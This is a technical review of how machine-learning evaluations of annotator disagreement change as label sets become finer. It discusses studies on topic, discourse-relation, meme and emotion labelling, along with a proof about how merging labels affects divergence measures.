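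After the competition, the organisers judged the new measures intuitive and robust, but did not report how teams would have ranked under cross-entropy. Teams adapted to the chosen measure. For example, one trained its model to minimise the Manhattan distance directly and tied for first place on the irony dataset.

### When the winner depends on the measure

Measures based on a single label can miss large differences between models. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) trained one kind of model on the emotion that most listeners heard in a recording and another on all the listeners' votes. Both kinds named the most common answer almost equally well, with average success rates per emotion of 0.731 and 0.736. But training on all the votes cut KL divergence from 1.22 to 0.51 and the Brier score against the votes from 0.24 to 0.16.

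Pastor and Oostdijk found a similar pattern in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026). Five annotators judged whether each of 1,482 tweets contained an argument with an unstated step. None of the fine-tuned models scored much above an F1 of 0.67 against the majority label. One that predicted the distribution of votes matched a simpler model on F1 but beat it on every measure of the distribution's shape. In medical imaging, *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) found that accounting for uncertain labels could substantially change the ranking of competing methods.

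*NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2025) compares five ways to give a model information about an annotator, such as an ID or a demographic profile, so that it can predict that annotator's answers. No method came first on every measure across the four LeWiDi datasets. On the sarcasm data, a different method came first on each of three measures.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. On the sarcasm data, all five methods were within 0.006 of one another on the distance measure and within 0.7 points on F1. On the irony data, the researchers describe one method as consistently best, but it had the lowest error rate on the development items and the highest on the test items. On VariErr NLI, four methods have an error rate of 0.705 and an F1 of 70.5, while the fifth has 0.695 and 69.5. The fifth method is best on error rate and worst on F1, but the figures are so alike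 that one column may repeat the other. The analysis also covers only predicting individual annotators' labels, so it can't show whether measures of distributions disagree.

*Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (Cui, Huang and Abeynayake, 2026) shows that cross-entropy and the soft Brier score can rank methods differently from Manhattan distance. The paper combines the predictions of several models on four datasets with two labels each, such as abusive or not. Its main method had the lowest cross-entropy and soft Brier score on all four datasets, but the lowest Manhattan distance on none. On the abuse dataset, this method had a cross-entropy of 0.21, compared with 0.57 for a simple vote among five models. But the vote had the lower Manhattan distance, 0.165 against 0.185, which corresponds to a distributional similarity of 0.92 against 0.91.

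Part of this conflict comes from how Cui and colleagues selected their models. Among the versions with the best trade-offs, they chose the one with the lowest cross-entropy, which favours that measure. On one dataset, the gap in Manhattan distance between their method and the best-scoring method was smaller than the typical variation between training runs. One baseline has a Manhattan distance of 4.81, though the maximum is 2, so at least one figure in the comparison is wrong or uses a different formula.

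## What happened when 10 topic labels became 100?

The claim that distributional similarity falls as labels become finer comes from a 2024 study by Barrett and colleagues, which introduced the score. They wanted to know whether people can recognise a text's "domain", a word researchers use loosely for whatever makes a model trained on one kind of text, such as news, do worse on another, such as fiction. They split domain into genre, the kind of source a text comes from, and topic, its subject. They asked people to label texts for both, then trained models on the answers.

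### The texts, the labels and the annotators

Barrett and colleagues took 9,124 single sentences and 1,796 five-sentence passages from GUM, a collection of English texts from 11 kinds of source, including academic writing, conversations, fiction, video blogs and how-to guides. Twelve paid annotators worked in groups of three, so every sentence and passage received three votes for its genre and three for its topic. The researchers shuffled the items so that nobody saw the same sentence both alone and inside a passage. They asked for about 150 items an hour, so annotators had about 24 seconds to choose a genre, a coarse topic and a fine topic, and the labels are therefore quick impressions.

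Genre labels can be checked against the known source of each text, but topic labels have no answer key. Annotators picked one of the Dewey Decimal system's ten main classes and one of its 100 divisions, or "no topic" for remarks such as "Ok" that have no clear subject. Under the guidelines, annotators were to keep the division and change the main class if the two conflicted.

That rule makes the labels nested, so the 10-topic and 100-topic results describe the same votes by the same people. But it also means the 10-topic votes may differ from those people would have cast if given only ten labels.

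### How far the annotators agreed

Barrett and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa that works for more than two annotators.

| Labels | Kappa on sentences | Kappa on passages |
|---|---|---|
| 11 genres | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| 10 topics | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 100 topics | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 topics | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Sorting the same votes into finer labels can raise kappa, though not raw agreement, because chance agreement becomes rarer. Kappa fell from the 10 main classes to the 100 divisions, so annotators agreed less on the divisions even after the correction for chance.

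The figures for 1,000 topics are harder to compare with the rest. Annotators used their remaining hours at the project's end to label 904 sentences and 172 passages at this level. They did not have to keep these labels consistent with their earlier ones, so the votes are not nested.

More context made genre easier to recognise. All the annotators labelled the sentence "Is that all that's left?" as conversation, though it comes from fiction. Their majority label matched the true source for 68% of sentences and 81% of passages. But the extra context did not improve agreement on 10 topics, and agreement on 100 topics was lower for passages than for sentences.

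Barrett and colleagues explain this by the "no topic" label, the most common topic label on single sentences. Much of the agreement on sentences was agreement that a short remark had no subject. Annotators used the label almost ten times as often on sentences as on passages. Once they could see a subject they had to choose one, and with 100 topics they had many more ways to differ. "No topic" also stays a single label in both sets, so people who choose it still agree when there are 100 topics, while people who agreed on science may split between astronomy and physics. This fits the larger fall in kappa on passages, 0.14 against 0.10 on sentences. Recalculating kappa without the "no topic" answers would test the explanation directly. If it is right, the lower figure for passages doesn't mean that people understood them less well.

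Agreement also falls with finer topics when language models do the labelling, and tired or careless people can't have caused that fall. In *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), the company Essential AI had language models label whole web pages with a free equivalent of the Dewey system. On a random sample of 2,017 pages, the average kappa between DeepSeek-V3 and two other models was 0.92 for main classes, 0.86 for divisions and 0.71 for the next level down. Each model could name two topics, and one topic in common counted as agreement, so these figures aren't comparable with those for Barrett and colleagues' annotators.

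### Ties and the rule of one topic per person

With three votes per item, a tie for first place means all three annotators chose different labels. Ties rose from about 10% of items with the 10 main classes to about 20% with the 100 divisions. Every tie on the main classes is also a tie on the divisions, so on the extra 10% or so of items, at least two annotators agreed on the main class but no two agreed on the division.

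Some of these ties may come from allowing each person only one topic. In *A Bit of This, a Bit of That*, Stahel, How and colleagues (2025) let annotators give old New Zealand newspaper articles up to four genres, each with a confidence score. One article is a humorous poem that could also count as a recipe and as advice. If three people all saw that mixture but could each name only one genre, they could produce a three-way tie without disagreeing about the article. The same could happen with a sentence that has several topics.

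### Four ways to train the model

Barrett and colleagues tested four language models on the true genres and kept the most accurate one, DeBERTa, which dates from 2021. They then trained it to predict the annotators' labels, using four methods. These methods used different targets for the earlier sentence with two votes for arts and one for social sciences.

| Method | What the model learns to predict | How this becomes a distribution |
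|---|---|---|
| Majority | Arts | The predicted label gets 100% |
| Per-label regression | 0.67 for arts, 0.33 for social sciences, 0 for each other label | The model outputs a number from 0 to 1 for every label |
| Per-label bins | The same shares, but as a choice among 0, 0.33, 0.66 and 1 for each label | The chosen values are the shares |
| Per annotator | Arts, arts, social sciences | The three predicted votes are counted |

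Similarity was lower with 100 topics than with 10, and higher for genre than for topic. The two per-label methods did better than the majority method. The paper gives these scores only in charts, so the exact size of the fall is unclear. The main charts combine sentences and passages, and models trained on each separately showed similar trends.

Later work supports training on vote shares rather than majority labels. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) tested both on three datasets of text and images. Models trained on the full vote shares had a lower KL divergence from the human distributions, and their uncertainty followed the annotators' disagreement more closely. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), training on majority labels again did substantially worse than training on vote shares, while training on labels repeatedly drawn from the votes did about as well as training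 on the shares.

The per-label methods also matched or beat the per-annotator method. Barrett and colleagues infer that models learn distributions more easily than the behaviour of annotators. That inference is less secure, because the per-annotator method predicts three votes per item, while 12 people did the labelling. If each output stands for a position among the three votes rather than a particular person, that output has to learn a blend of several people's habits.

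### Accuracy and the rare topics

Barrett and colleagues give exact accuracy and macro-F1 percentages for the majority method. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare topic counts as much as a common one.

| Labels | Accuracy, sentences | Macro-F1, sentences | Accuracy, passages | Macro-F1, passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 genres | 75.88 | 67.04 | 80.83 | 74.97 |
| 10 topics | 75.56 | 60.54 | 67.74 | 50.35 |
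| 100 topics | 64.55 | 18.43 | 52.35 | 16.04 |

When the number of topics rose from 10 to 100, accuracy on sentences fell by 11 points and macro-F1 fell by 42. The model handled the common labels fairly well but failed on most of the rare ones. For comparison, a model with an F1 of 92 on 20 topics and 0 on the other 80 would have a macro-F1 of 18.4. The training data had 6,911 sentences, fewer than 70 per topic on average, and a large share of them were labelled "no topic" or social sciences. The macro-F1 on passages is rough because the test set had only 221 passages, about two per topic.

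Ties account for some of the lost accuracy. When labels tied, the one listed first counted as the majority label, and the model had no way to predict which one that was. If it named the winning label on a third of the tied sentences, which is about the best we could expect, its accuracy on the remaining sentences fell from about 80% to 72%. If it never named the winning label, its accuracy on the remaining sentences fell from 84% to 81%. Ties could therefore explain between 3 and 8 of the 11 points lost.

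The number of labels can't explain everything, because on passages the model was 13 points more accurate on genre than on the 10 topics. Barrett and colleagues describe topic as having fewer labels than genre, but both have 11 if "no topic" is counted. Annotators also agreed more on a passage's genre than on its topic, so genre may be easier to recognise from five sentences. On single sentences the two accuracies were almost the same, perhaps because "no topic" is an easy answer for very short remarks.

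The 100 topics also divide some subjects more finely than others. Barrett and colleagues note that six of Dewey's ten divisions of religion are about Christianity, while Buddhism comes under "other religions". Annotators who agree that a sentence is about Christianity can still choose different divisions, which is much less likely for a sentence about Buddhism.

### Is disagreement what the model gets wrong?

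Barrett and colleagues take the lower similarity with 100 topics to show that it is "difficult for models to calibrate to diverging human judgments", meaning that the model struggles to learn how people divide between labels. But the score would also fall if the model just couldn't tell fine topics apart, even when the annotators all agree. Suppose all three annotators choose astronomy, and the model gives half its probability to astronomy and half to physics. The model scores 1 with 10 topics, because both are science, and 0.50 with 100.

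The macro-F1 of 18 suggests that much of the problem is failure to recognise topics, since a model can score that low only by missing many majority labels. Disagreement could still contribute, because the majority label for a rare topic may rest on two votes or on a tie. Scoring unanimous and divided items separately would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a model that recognises fine-grained topics but misjudges disagreement should still score well on the unanimous items.

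Finer labels also lower the highest score that two of the training methods can reach, for a reason that has little to do with calibration. When three annotators choose three different labels, a majority-trained model can't score above 0.33. The move to 100 topics turned another 10% of items into ties like this. With 10 topics, a perfect one-label model would have scored at least 0.67 on those items, so they lower its best possible average by at least 0.03.

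Small errors add up in per-label regression. If the model gives the right label its full value but also gives 0.002 to each of ten labels that nobody chose, its score falls by 0.01. With 100 such labels, the score falls by 0.10, or by more if the researchers rescale the values. The version with bins can avoid this by predicting exactly 0 for those labels.

We can't tell from the study how much each of these effects contributed. Barrett and colleagues scored models at only two levels of topic, so we also don't know whether scores would keep falling at 1,000 labels or level off. They had only three votes per item. All the reported similarity scores come from one model, DeBERTa, which they picked for its accuracy on genre. They did not ask a large language model to estimate the distribution.

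The similarity scores also had no human or chance baseline, so a low score with 100 topics can't be compared with what another group of people, or a predictor that ignores the text, would get. A human baseline could be low. When Essential AI had six people label 1,150 web pages in two groups of three, each person agreed more with two language models than with the other people in their group. That result averages topic with three other kinds of label, so it may not hold for topic alone.

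## Does the match also worsen with finer labels in other data?

Barrett and colleagues tested one dataset, with three votes per item. The closest repeats of their comparison use DiscoGeM, a collection of English passages with about ten votes per item and labels at three nested levels. In those repeats, models also matched the annotators less closely as the labels became finer. Evidence from memes, photographs and medical images suggests the same pattern less directly, while one study of rating scales found no steady decline.

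### The missing word between two sentences

DiscoGeM's labels describe the unstated link between neighbouring sentences, as in the earlier extract about failed exams. *A Multi-Task and Multi-Label Classification Model for Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Costa and Kosseim, 2024) gives a shorter example: "The lights flickered. The power went out." A reader could join these sentences with "then" or "because".

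DiscoGeM's annotators did not need to know any linguistic terms. Each annotator first typed a word or phrase that joined the two sentences, then picked the closest match from a short list (Yung, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024, *Prompting Implicit Discourse Relation Annotation*). Someone who typed "however" might have to choose between "despite" and "in contrast". The researchers then translated that choice into a label.

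"Because" and "so" both express cause, so they share a label at the two coarser levels. The finest level separates them by whether the second sentence gives the reason or the result. "Then" expresses time, which is a different label even at the coarsest level.

Costa and Kosseim used 4 labels at the coarsest level: time, cause or condition, comparison, and expansion, in which one sentence adds to the other. They used 14 labels at the middle level and 22 at the finest, not counting two that received no votes. Because the labels are nested, all three levels describe the same answers. The task is less varied than the label counts imply, because at the middle level three labels received 70% of the votes and four others together received less than half a percent.

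Annotators disagreed about most items. Yung and colleagues report that an item received 6.3 different labels on average at the finest level. When ten votes cover six labels, no label can have more than five. Stray votes explain only some of this spread. In 73% of the 1,252 test items used by Yung, Ahmad and colleagues, at least two middle-level labels had two or more votes each.

### Results with 4, 14 and 22 labels

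Costa and Kosseim trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to predict the vote shares at all three levels at once. They scored it by Jensen-Shannon distance, where lower is better.

| | 4 labels | 14 labels | 22 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.299 | 0.446 | 0.523 |
| Baseline | 0.519 | 0.636 | 0.714 |

The baseline imitates ten annotators who vote without reading the text. For each item, it draws ten labels at random, with common labels more likely to come up, and uses each label's share of the draws as its prediction. At the coarsest level, about half of its draws are "expansion" because about half of all votes are. The random draws add noise, so a predictor that used the overall label frequencies for every item would probably do somewhat better.

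The model beat the baseline, which doesn't use the text, at every level, but both got worse as the labels became finer. The model's distance from the annotators rose by 0.224 and the baseline's by 0.195. With 22 labels, the model's distance was about 0.52, which was better than the baseline's at that level but only about equal to the baseline's with 4 labels. A rising distance therefore doesn't by itself show that the model is bad at fine distinctions.

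The training method may also have favoured the coarse labels. Costa and Kosseim trained the model to reduce its average error per label, summed over the three levels. Misplacing 20% of the probability therefore counted more than five times as much with 4 labels as with 22, because the error was averaged over fewer labels. The three levels share most of the model, so this weighting may have pushed it towards getting the coarse labels right.

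The size of the increase depended on the training method. In a second version, trained with cross-entropy, the distance rose more than in the first, from 0.323 with 4 labels to 0.634 with 22. Yet the second version was better at predicting the most popular label at the finest level, with an F1 score of 50.8 against 41.6.

The model also has a separate output for each level, and its fine predictions don't have to add up to its coarse ones. When the cross-entropy version predicted "cause" as the top label at the middle level, it predicted the matching coarse label only 62% of the time. These mismatches aren't necessarily contradictions. If four annotators choose "cause" and six split evenly between two kinds of expansion, "cause" is the most common label at the middle level, but "expansion" is the most common at the coarse level.

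A follow-up, *Multi-Lingual Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition with Multi-Label Hierarchical Learning* (Costa and Kosseim, 2025), fed the coarse predictions into the finer ones. On the same collection, the distances rose from 0.302 to 0.435 to 0.506 as the labels became finer, so the match still worsened, but slightly less than before. It also worsened in DiscoGeM 2.0, which covers four languages.

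### Results with 5 and 17 labels

Yung and colleagues used version 1.5 of DiscoGeM and kept "no relation" as a label, which gave them 5 labels at the coarse level and 17 at the middle level. They trained a separate model for each level, so the two sets of labels did not share one model's capacity. They also reported the Manhattan distance, which converts exactly into distributional similarity.

| Model | Manhattan, 5 labels | Manhattan, 17 labels | Similarity, 5 labels | Similarity, 17 labels |
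|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on vote shares | 0.547 | 0.878 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Annotator profiles | 0.367 | 1.187 | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The annotator-profile model averages its predictions for the ten people who labelled an item, so unlike the model trained on vote shares, it requires a record of who labelled each test item. It matched the annotators better than the vote-share model with 5 labels, but worse with 17. A researcher who chose between the two models using the 5-label results would have picked the worse one for 17 labels.

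However, the profile model's lead with 5 labels depends on the measure. It also led on Euclidean distance, but the vote-share model was slightly ahead on cross-entropy (1.34 against 1.40) and Jensen-Shannon divergence (0.118 against 0.123). With 17 labels, the vote-share model led on all four measures.

Yung and colleagues think that coarse labels hide some of the noise in people's answers. A careless or uncertain choice often falls in the same broad category as a considered one, but less often in the same narrow category. To see where the profile model failed, they grouped annotators by how closely their answers followed the majority's. With 5 labels, the model predicted the answers of those who followed it least almost as accurately as the answers of those who followed it most (81% correct against 85%). With 17 labels, accuracy fell to 25% for the first group and 44% for the second.

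A lack of examples for some annotators doesn't seem to explain the decline. With 17 labels, accuracy was 44% for annotators who had labelled an average of 540 training items and 43% for those who had labelled an average of 93. But finer labels mean fewer examples per label for every annotator, so this comparison can't rule out a general shortage of data.

A model trained to recognise every label with at least a fifth of the votes also got worse, with its Manhattan distance rising from 0.630 to 1.021. Only the model trained on majority labels appeared to improve, with its Jensen-Shannon divergence falling from 0.748 with 5 labels to 0.371 with 17. However, its 5-label figures can't all be right. The divergence can't exceed half the Manhattan distance, which for this model is 0.285, and the Euclidean distance is also too large for that Manhattan distance.

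### Memes at three levels of detail

The EXIST 2026 competition on sexist memes offers a comparison outside DiscoGeM. Teams predicted the spread of annotators' answers to three questions about the same 1,053 test memes. The first asks whether a meme is sexist. The second asks whether a sexist meme promotes or condemns sexism, which gives three labels, including "not sexist". The third asks which of five categories, such as stereotyping and objectification, a sexist meme falls into, and annotators can choose several.

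In *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*, Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues (2026) report official scores of 0.54, 0.43 and 0.35 for their best entries on the three questions, ordered from coarsest to finest, where higher is better. These entries ranked fourth on the first two questions and top on the third. At least four entries therefore scored 0.54 or more on the coarsest question, while none scored above 0.35 on the finest, so the lower score is not due only to a weakness in one team's system.

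Unlike distributional similarity, the EXIST score weights labels by how informative they are. The last question also has a different format, so it is hard to tell how large a loss the drop from 0.54 to 0.35 represents. On training data the team set aside for testing, cross-entropy rose from about 0.93 on the first question to about 1.5 on the second, but cross-entropy also rises when annotators disagree more.

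The annotators did disagree more on the finer labels. *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (2026) reports agreement on the 3,984 memes in the previous year's training set, each labelled by six people. Kappa was 0.28 on whether a meme was sexist and about 0.19 on its intention. Among the five categories, the lowest kappa was 0.10, for hatred or non-sexual violence towards women. Kappa tends to be low for rare categories, so this figure can't be taken as the overall agreement on categories.

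### Emotions, photographs and skin conditions

Emotion labels also fall into natural families. *GoEmotions* (2020) introduced a collection of Reddit comments with 27 emotion labels plus "neutral". *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) notes that models performed better when *GoEmotions* merged these labels into a few basic emotions. That result concerns how well the models recognised emotions, so it doesn't show whether merging the labels also brought them closer to the spread of annotators' answers.

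People also make more mistakes with finer labels. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), people sorted 50,000 small photographs into 20 broad classes and then into 100 narrow ones. Judged against the photographs' original labels, 25.6% of the broad labels and 40.2% of the narrow ones were wrong. About a fifth of the photographs given the right broad label were therefore given the wrong narrow one. Each photograph was labelled by only one person, so there is no distribution of answers to compare with a model's.

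Merging medical labels into broader groups doesn't always remove disagreement. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) examines photographs of skin problems for which dermatologists had ranked the likely diagnoses. The photographs covered 419 possible conditions, each classed as low, medium or high risk. For every case, the researchers used the rankings to generate many plausible label distributions and measured how often the same label came out on top. This certainty was higher on average for the three risk levels than for the 419 conditions, but it stayed low for many cases.

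In one such case, the leading diagnoses among six dermatologists were hemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Merging the conditions into risk levels doesn't improve agreement here because the two diagnoses belong to different levels. It would if the dermatologists were choosing between two harmless growths. How much a coarser set of labels improves agreement depends on which labels people disagree about as well as on how many labels there are. The study measured how certain the experts were about conditions and about risk, but didn't test whether a model's predictions matched the experts' distributions better for risk than for conditions.

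### A case with no steady decline

Human and model ratings do not always agree less on a longer scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items on scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items included summaries, answers to open-ended questions and possibly toxic statements. Each student rated every item on all three scales, in random order.

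The researchers averaged the students' ratings and the models' ratings for each item, then compared the two sets of averages with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the sets are identical. The correlation was 0.853 on the shortest scale, 0.805 on the middle one and 0.840 on the longest. Agreement on how similar two sentences were was highest on the scale from 0 to 100, but agreement on the quality of answers to open-ended questions was highest on the scale from 0 to 10.

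This result doesn't contradict the findings from DiscoGeM, because the test was different. Comparing averages ignores how far the students disagreed with one another. Raters could also use fractions on every scale, so a rating of 4.1 on the scale from 0 to 5 could be as fine a distinction as any on the longest scale. The intraclass correlation also treats 80 and 81 out of 100 as nearly the same answer, while distributional similarity treats them as different labels.

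### Why different datasets can't settle the question

Comparing published scores across datasets would be easier, but it would not isolate the effect of finer labels, because the datasets differ in much more than their number of labels. Yung and colleagues compare DiscoGeM with three other datasets that researchers have used to model individual annotators, two of them about hate speech. The three have only two labels each, but they also have between three and six votes per item instead of ten, and their pools of annotators range from 6 people to 334. A lower score on DiscoGeM could come from any of these differences, or from the difficulty of the task.

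Scores vary widely even when the number of labels stays the same. Pavlovic and Poesio tested GPT-3.5 on datasets with yes-or-no questions, and its similarity differed by up to 0.18 between them. The vote-share model's similarity fell by about as much on DiscoGeM between 5 and 17 labels.

The amount of disagreement can produce such gaps within a single dataset. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, tested models on 2,000 GoEmotions comments, using the same 28 labels throughout. A RoBERTa model trained on the dataset had an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.10 on comments where all annotators agreed, but 0.30 across the whole sample. Four larger language models without that training also did worse as disagreement rose. The average also depends on which comments the sample includes. All annotators agreed on a quarter of the sample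 but only 13.6% of the full dataset, and no two annotators shared a label on another quarter of the sample but only 6.3% of the full dataset.

Some labels are also easier than others. Inoshita and colleagues found that models tracked people's use of "gratitude" and "love" fairly well, partly because obvious words tend to signal these emotions. The models did much worse on "approval" and "realization", which readers often have to infer from context. A dataset with 28 obvious emotions could therefore produce better scores than a dataset with 10 subtle ones.

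The same passages can receive different labels under the same scheme if the annotators and instructions change. DiscoGeM contains 302 passages that experts had already labelled for the Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of newspaper articles from which DiscoGeM takes its labels. Costa and Kosseim found that the experts' label matched the crowd's most popular label on only 30.5% of these passages. On 28.8%, no crowd annotator had chosen the experts' label.

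Within each dataset, the version of their model trained with cross-entropy had a lower F1 score with 14 labels than with 4. But its score with 14 labels on DiscoGeM (56.0) was higher than its score with 4 labels on one of the treebank's test sets (50.4), so a comparison across datasets could wrongly suggest that finer labels are easier. The model had trained only on DiscoGeM, which explains much of the gap between the datasets.

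Datasets also differ in how they handle unsure annotators. GoEmotions annotators were told to choose "neutral" if they weren't certain that a comment expressed any emotion, so "neutral" can mean either no emotion or doubt. Each comment normally had three annotators, but two more were added when no two of the three shared a label, so the most contested comments had more votes. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), which compares three datasets, warns that missing answers and deliberate abstentions can look like disagreement. Suppose three of five annotators call a sentence sad and the other two skip it. Sadness gets 100% if the researchers count only the answers they received, but 60% if they treat skipping as a separate label.

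Researchers can correct for some of these differences. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models predict groups of people's answers, rescales the total variation distance by how far a uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability, is from the human answers in each dataset. This matters because a uniform guess gets a different raw score in each dataset. If annotators always agree, its distributional similarity is 0.50 with two labels but only 0.01 with 100. The correction makes datasets more comparable in this respect, but it can't remove the effects of different texts, annotators or instructions. Only comparing the same votes at two levels of detail holds those constant.

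## How much of the fall follows from splitting labels?

Some of the fall comes from how the score is calculated, even when the votes are the same. Summing the fine votes and the model's fine predictions into coarse labels can raise the similarity or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. Splitting labels therefore can't raise the score, but this doesn't determine how much the score falls, if at all. It also holds only if the coarse prediction is the sum of the fine ones, which most studies of label granularity don't ensure.

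### Why merging labels never lowers the score

Suppose ten annotators each label a sentence with one of four Dewey divisions. Astronomy and physics belong to science, and painting and music belong to arts.

| | Annotators | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Physics | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Painting | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Music | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Science in total | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
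| Arts in total | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With four labels, model E is off by 0.2 on astronomy and 0.2 on physics, so its similarity is 1 − ½ × 0.4 = 0.80. With two labels, it matches the annotators exactly and scores 1, because its errors on astronomy and physics cancel when the two are merged into science.

The proof applies the same idea to any set of nested labels. The difference on a coarse label is the sum of the differences on the fine labels inside it. Positive and negative differences can cancel in that sum, so

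|Σ (xₗ − yₗ)| ≤ Σ |xₗ − yₗ|

where both sums run over the fine labels inside one coarse label. The left side is what the coarse label contributes to the total difference, and the right side is what its fine labels contribute. The total is therefore never larger with coarse labels than with fine ones. Since the score is 1 minus half that total, the coarse score is never lower. This is true of every item, so it is also true of the average over a dataset.

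This also follows from the fact that the score falls short of 1 by the largest gap between the probabilities the two distributions give to any set of labels. Every set of coarse labels corresponds to a set of fine labels, but fine labels also form sets that cut across the coarse ones, such as astronomy and painting. Splitting labels therefore adds sets to compare without removing any, so the largest gap can grow but can't shrink.

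### How much the score can fall

Splitting a coarse label lowers the score by the total of the model's overestimates or the total of its underestimates within that label, whichever is smaller, because that much error cancels when the fine labels are merged. Model E overestimates physics by 0.2 and underestimates astronomy by 0.2, so splitting their coarse label lowers its score by 0.2, from 1 to 0.80.

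Splitting labels doesn't change the score if the model's errors within each coarse label all go in the same direction. Model F gives too little probability to both sciences and too much to both arts, and it scores 0.80 with either two labels or four.

At the other extreme, a model can lose most of its score when labels are split. Suppose it always recognises the main class but spreads its probability evenly over that class's ten divisions. If all three annotators choose the same main class, it scores 1 with 10 topics. With 100 topics, it scores 0.10 if they also agree on the division, and 0.30 if they choose three different ones.

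These losses reflect real errors, so a correction should not remove them. Model E confused astronomy with physics, and the mistake did not affect the coarse score. But the proof shows that the fall is not evidence that the model handles disagreement worse on fine labels, because a single set of predictions can produce both scores.

### The same rule for other measures

The proof is a special case of the data-processing inequality, which *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) describes as the principle that transforming data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. Merging labels is one such transformation. Someone told only that a vote went to science knows less than someone told that it went to astronomy.

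The inequality holds for a family of measures called f-divergences. These take the ratio of the two probabilities for each label, apply a convex function to it (one whose curve never bends downwards), and average the results, weighted by one of the distributions. When labels merge, the new ratio is a weighted average of the old ones. For example, Model E's ratios of annotators' share to model probability are 2 for astronomy and ½ for physics, and the ratio is 1 when the two are merged into science. A convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function's values, so merging labels can't increase the divergence.

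*Information Measures* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) lists total variation distance and KL divergence among the well-known members of this family. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of two KL divergences, so it follows the same rule, as does its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance.

| | Model E, 4 labels | Model E, 2 labels | Model F, 4 labels | Model F, 2 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
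| Distributional similarity | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| KL divergence | 0.20 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.049 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.029 |
| Cross-entropy | 2.05 | 0.97 | 1.99 | 1.09 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.28 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Soft Brier score | 0.08 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Merging the fine labels lowers model F's KL divergence slightly but doesn't change its similarity. KL divergence stays the same only if the ratio of the annotators' proportion to the model's probability is equal for all the fine labels within a coarse one. These ratios differ for model F, which underestimates astronomy by a factor of 1.3 and physics by a factor of 2.

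### Euclidean distance can move the other way

Model F's differences are 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, which give a Euclidean distance of 0.20. Merging the labels changes the differences to 0.2 and −0.2 and raises the distance to 0.28. Splitting the labels therefore makes model F look better on this measure, because squaring penalizes one large error more than several small ones with the same total.

Splitting labels can greatly reduce Euclidean distance. Suppose the annotators' votes are spread evenly over the ten divisions of science and a model spreads its probability evenly over the ten divisions of arts. The model is completely wrong, and its distributional similarity is 0 with both the 10 main classes and the 100 divisions. But its Euclidean distance is 1.41 with the main classes and only 0.45 with the divisions. A researcher using Euclidean distance could report that a model improved as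 the labels became finer, even though it had learned nothing about them.

Jiao and colleagues show that, with three or more labels, a measure that adds up a separate contribution from each label obeys the data-processing inequality only if it is an f-divergence. The soft Brier score is not an f-divergence, but it obeys the inequality when there are only two labels, so tests on yes-or-no data won't reveal the violations that can occur with more labels.

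### Cross-entropy and Wasserstein distance

Cross-entropy gets worse even for a perfect model. A model that matched the ten annotators' shares exactly would score 0.97 with two labels and 1.85 with four. The extra 0.88 comes from the annotators' disagreement about which science and which art to choose. If all ten had chosen astronomy, a perfect model would score 0 at both levels.

Splitting labels also never lowers an imperfect model's cross-entropy, because the model gives a coarse label at least as much probability as any fine label inside it. KL divergence leaves out the part of the rise that comes from the annotators.

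Wasserstein distance, by contrast, grows because a longer scale allows larger distances. Suppose all annotators choose 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the model chooses 5, so the distance is 1. If each point is split into two, the annotators' 4 becomes 7 or 8 and the model's 5 becomes 9 or 10, so the distance between a single annotator's answer and the model's can be 1, 2 or 3.

Dividing the Wasserstein distance by the length of the scale removes the effect of the scale's numbering. Ruiz and colleagues do the same for a different measure, the distance between individual annotators' predicted and actual ratings. In the example, the Wasserstein distance would go from 25% of the maximum to between 11% and 33%, so the corrected distance can fall or rise.

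Wasserstein distance also gives a smaller penalty for small disagreements that the finer scale exposes. If the annotators all choose 7 and the model chooses 8, both answers count as 4 on the coarser scale. Moving to the finer scale cuts distributional similarity from 1 to 0, but Wasserstein distance rises only from 0 to 1, out of a possible 9.

### When the proof does not apply

The proof compares one set of predictions at two levels, but many studies use a different set at each level. Barrett and colleagues trained models on the 10 topics and the 100 topics as separate targets, and Yung and colleagues trained a separate model for each level of DiscoGeM. In such studies, a model trained on fine labels could in principle score higher than one trained on coarse labels.

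Training choices change the size of the fall. In their follow-up study, Costa and Kosseim compared one model trained on all three levels of DiscoGeM 2.0 with three models each trained on a single level. On the English passages, the joint model's Jensen-Shannon distance rose from 0.331 at the coarsest level to 0.548 at the finest, an increase of about 0.22. For the separate models, it rose from 0.342 to 0.589, an increase about 0.03 larger. The separate models had neither shared training nor coarse predictions fed into the finer ones, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two helped the joint model more.

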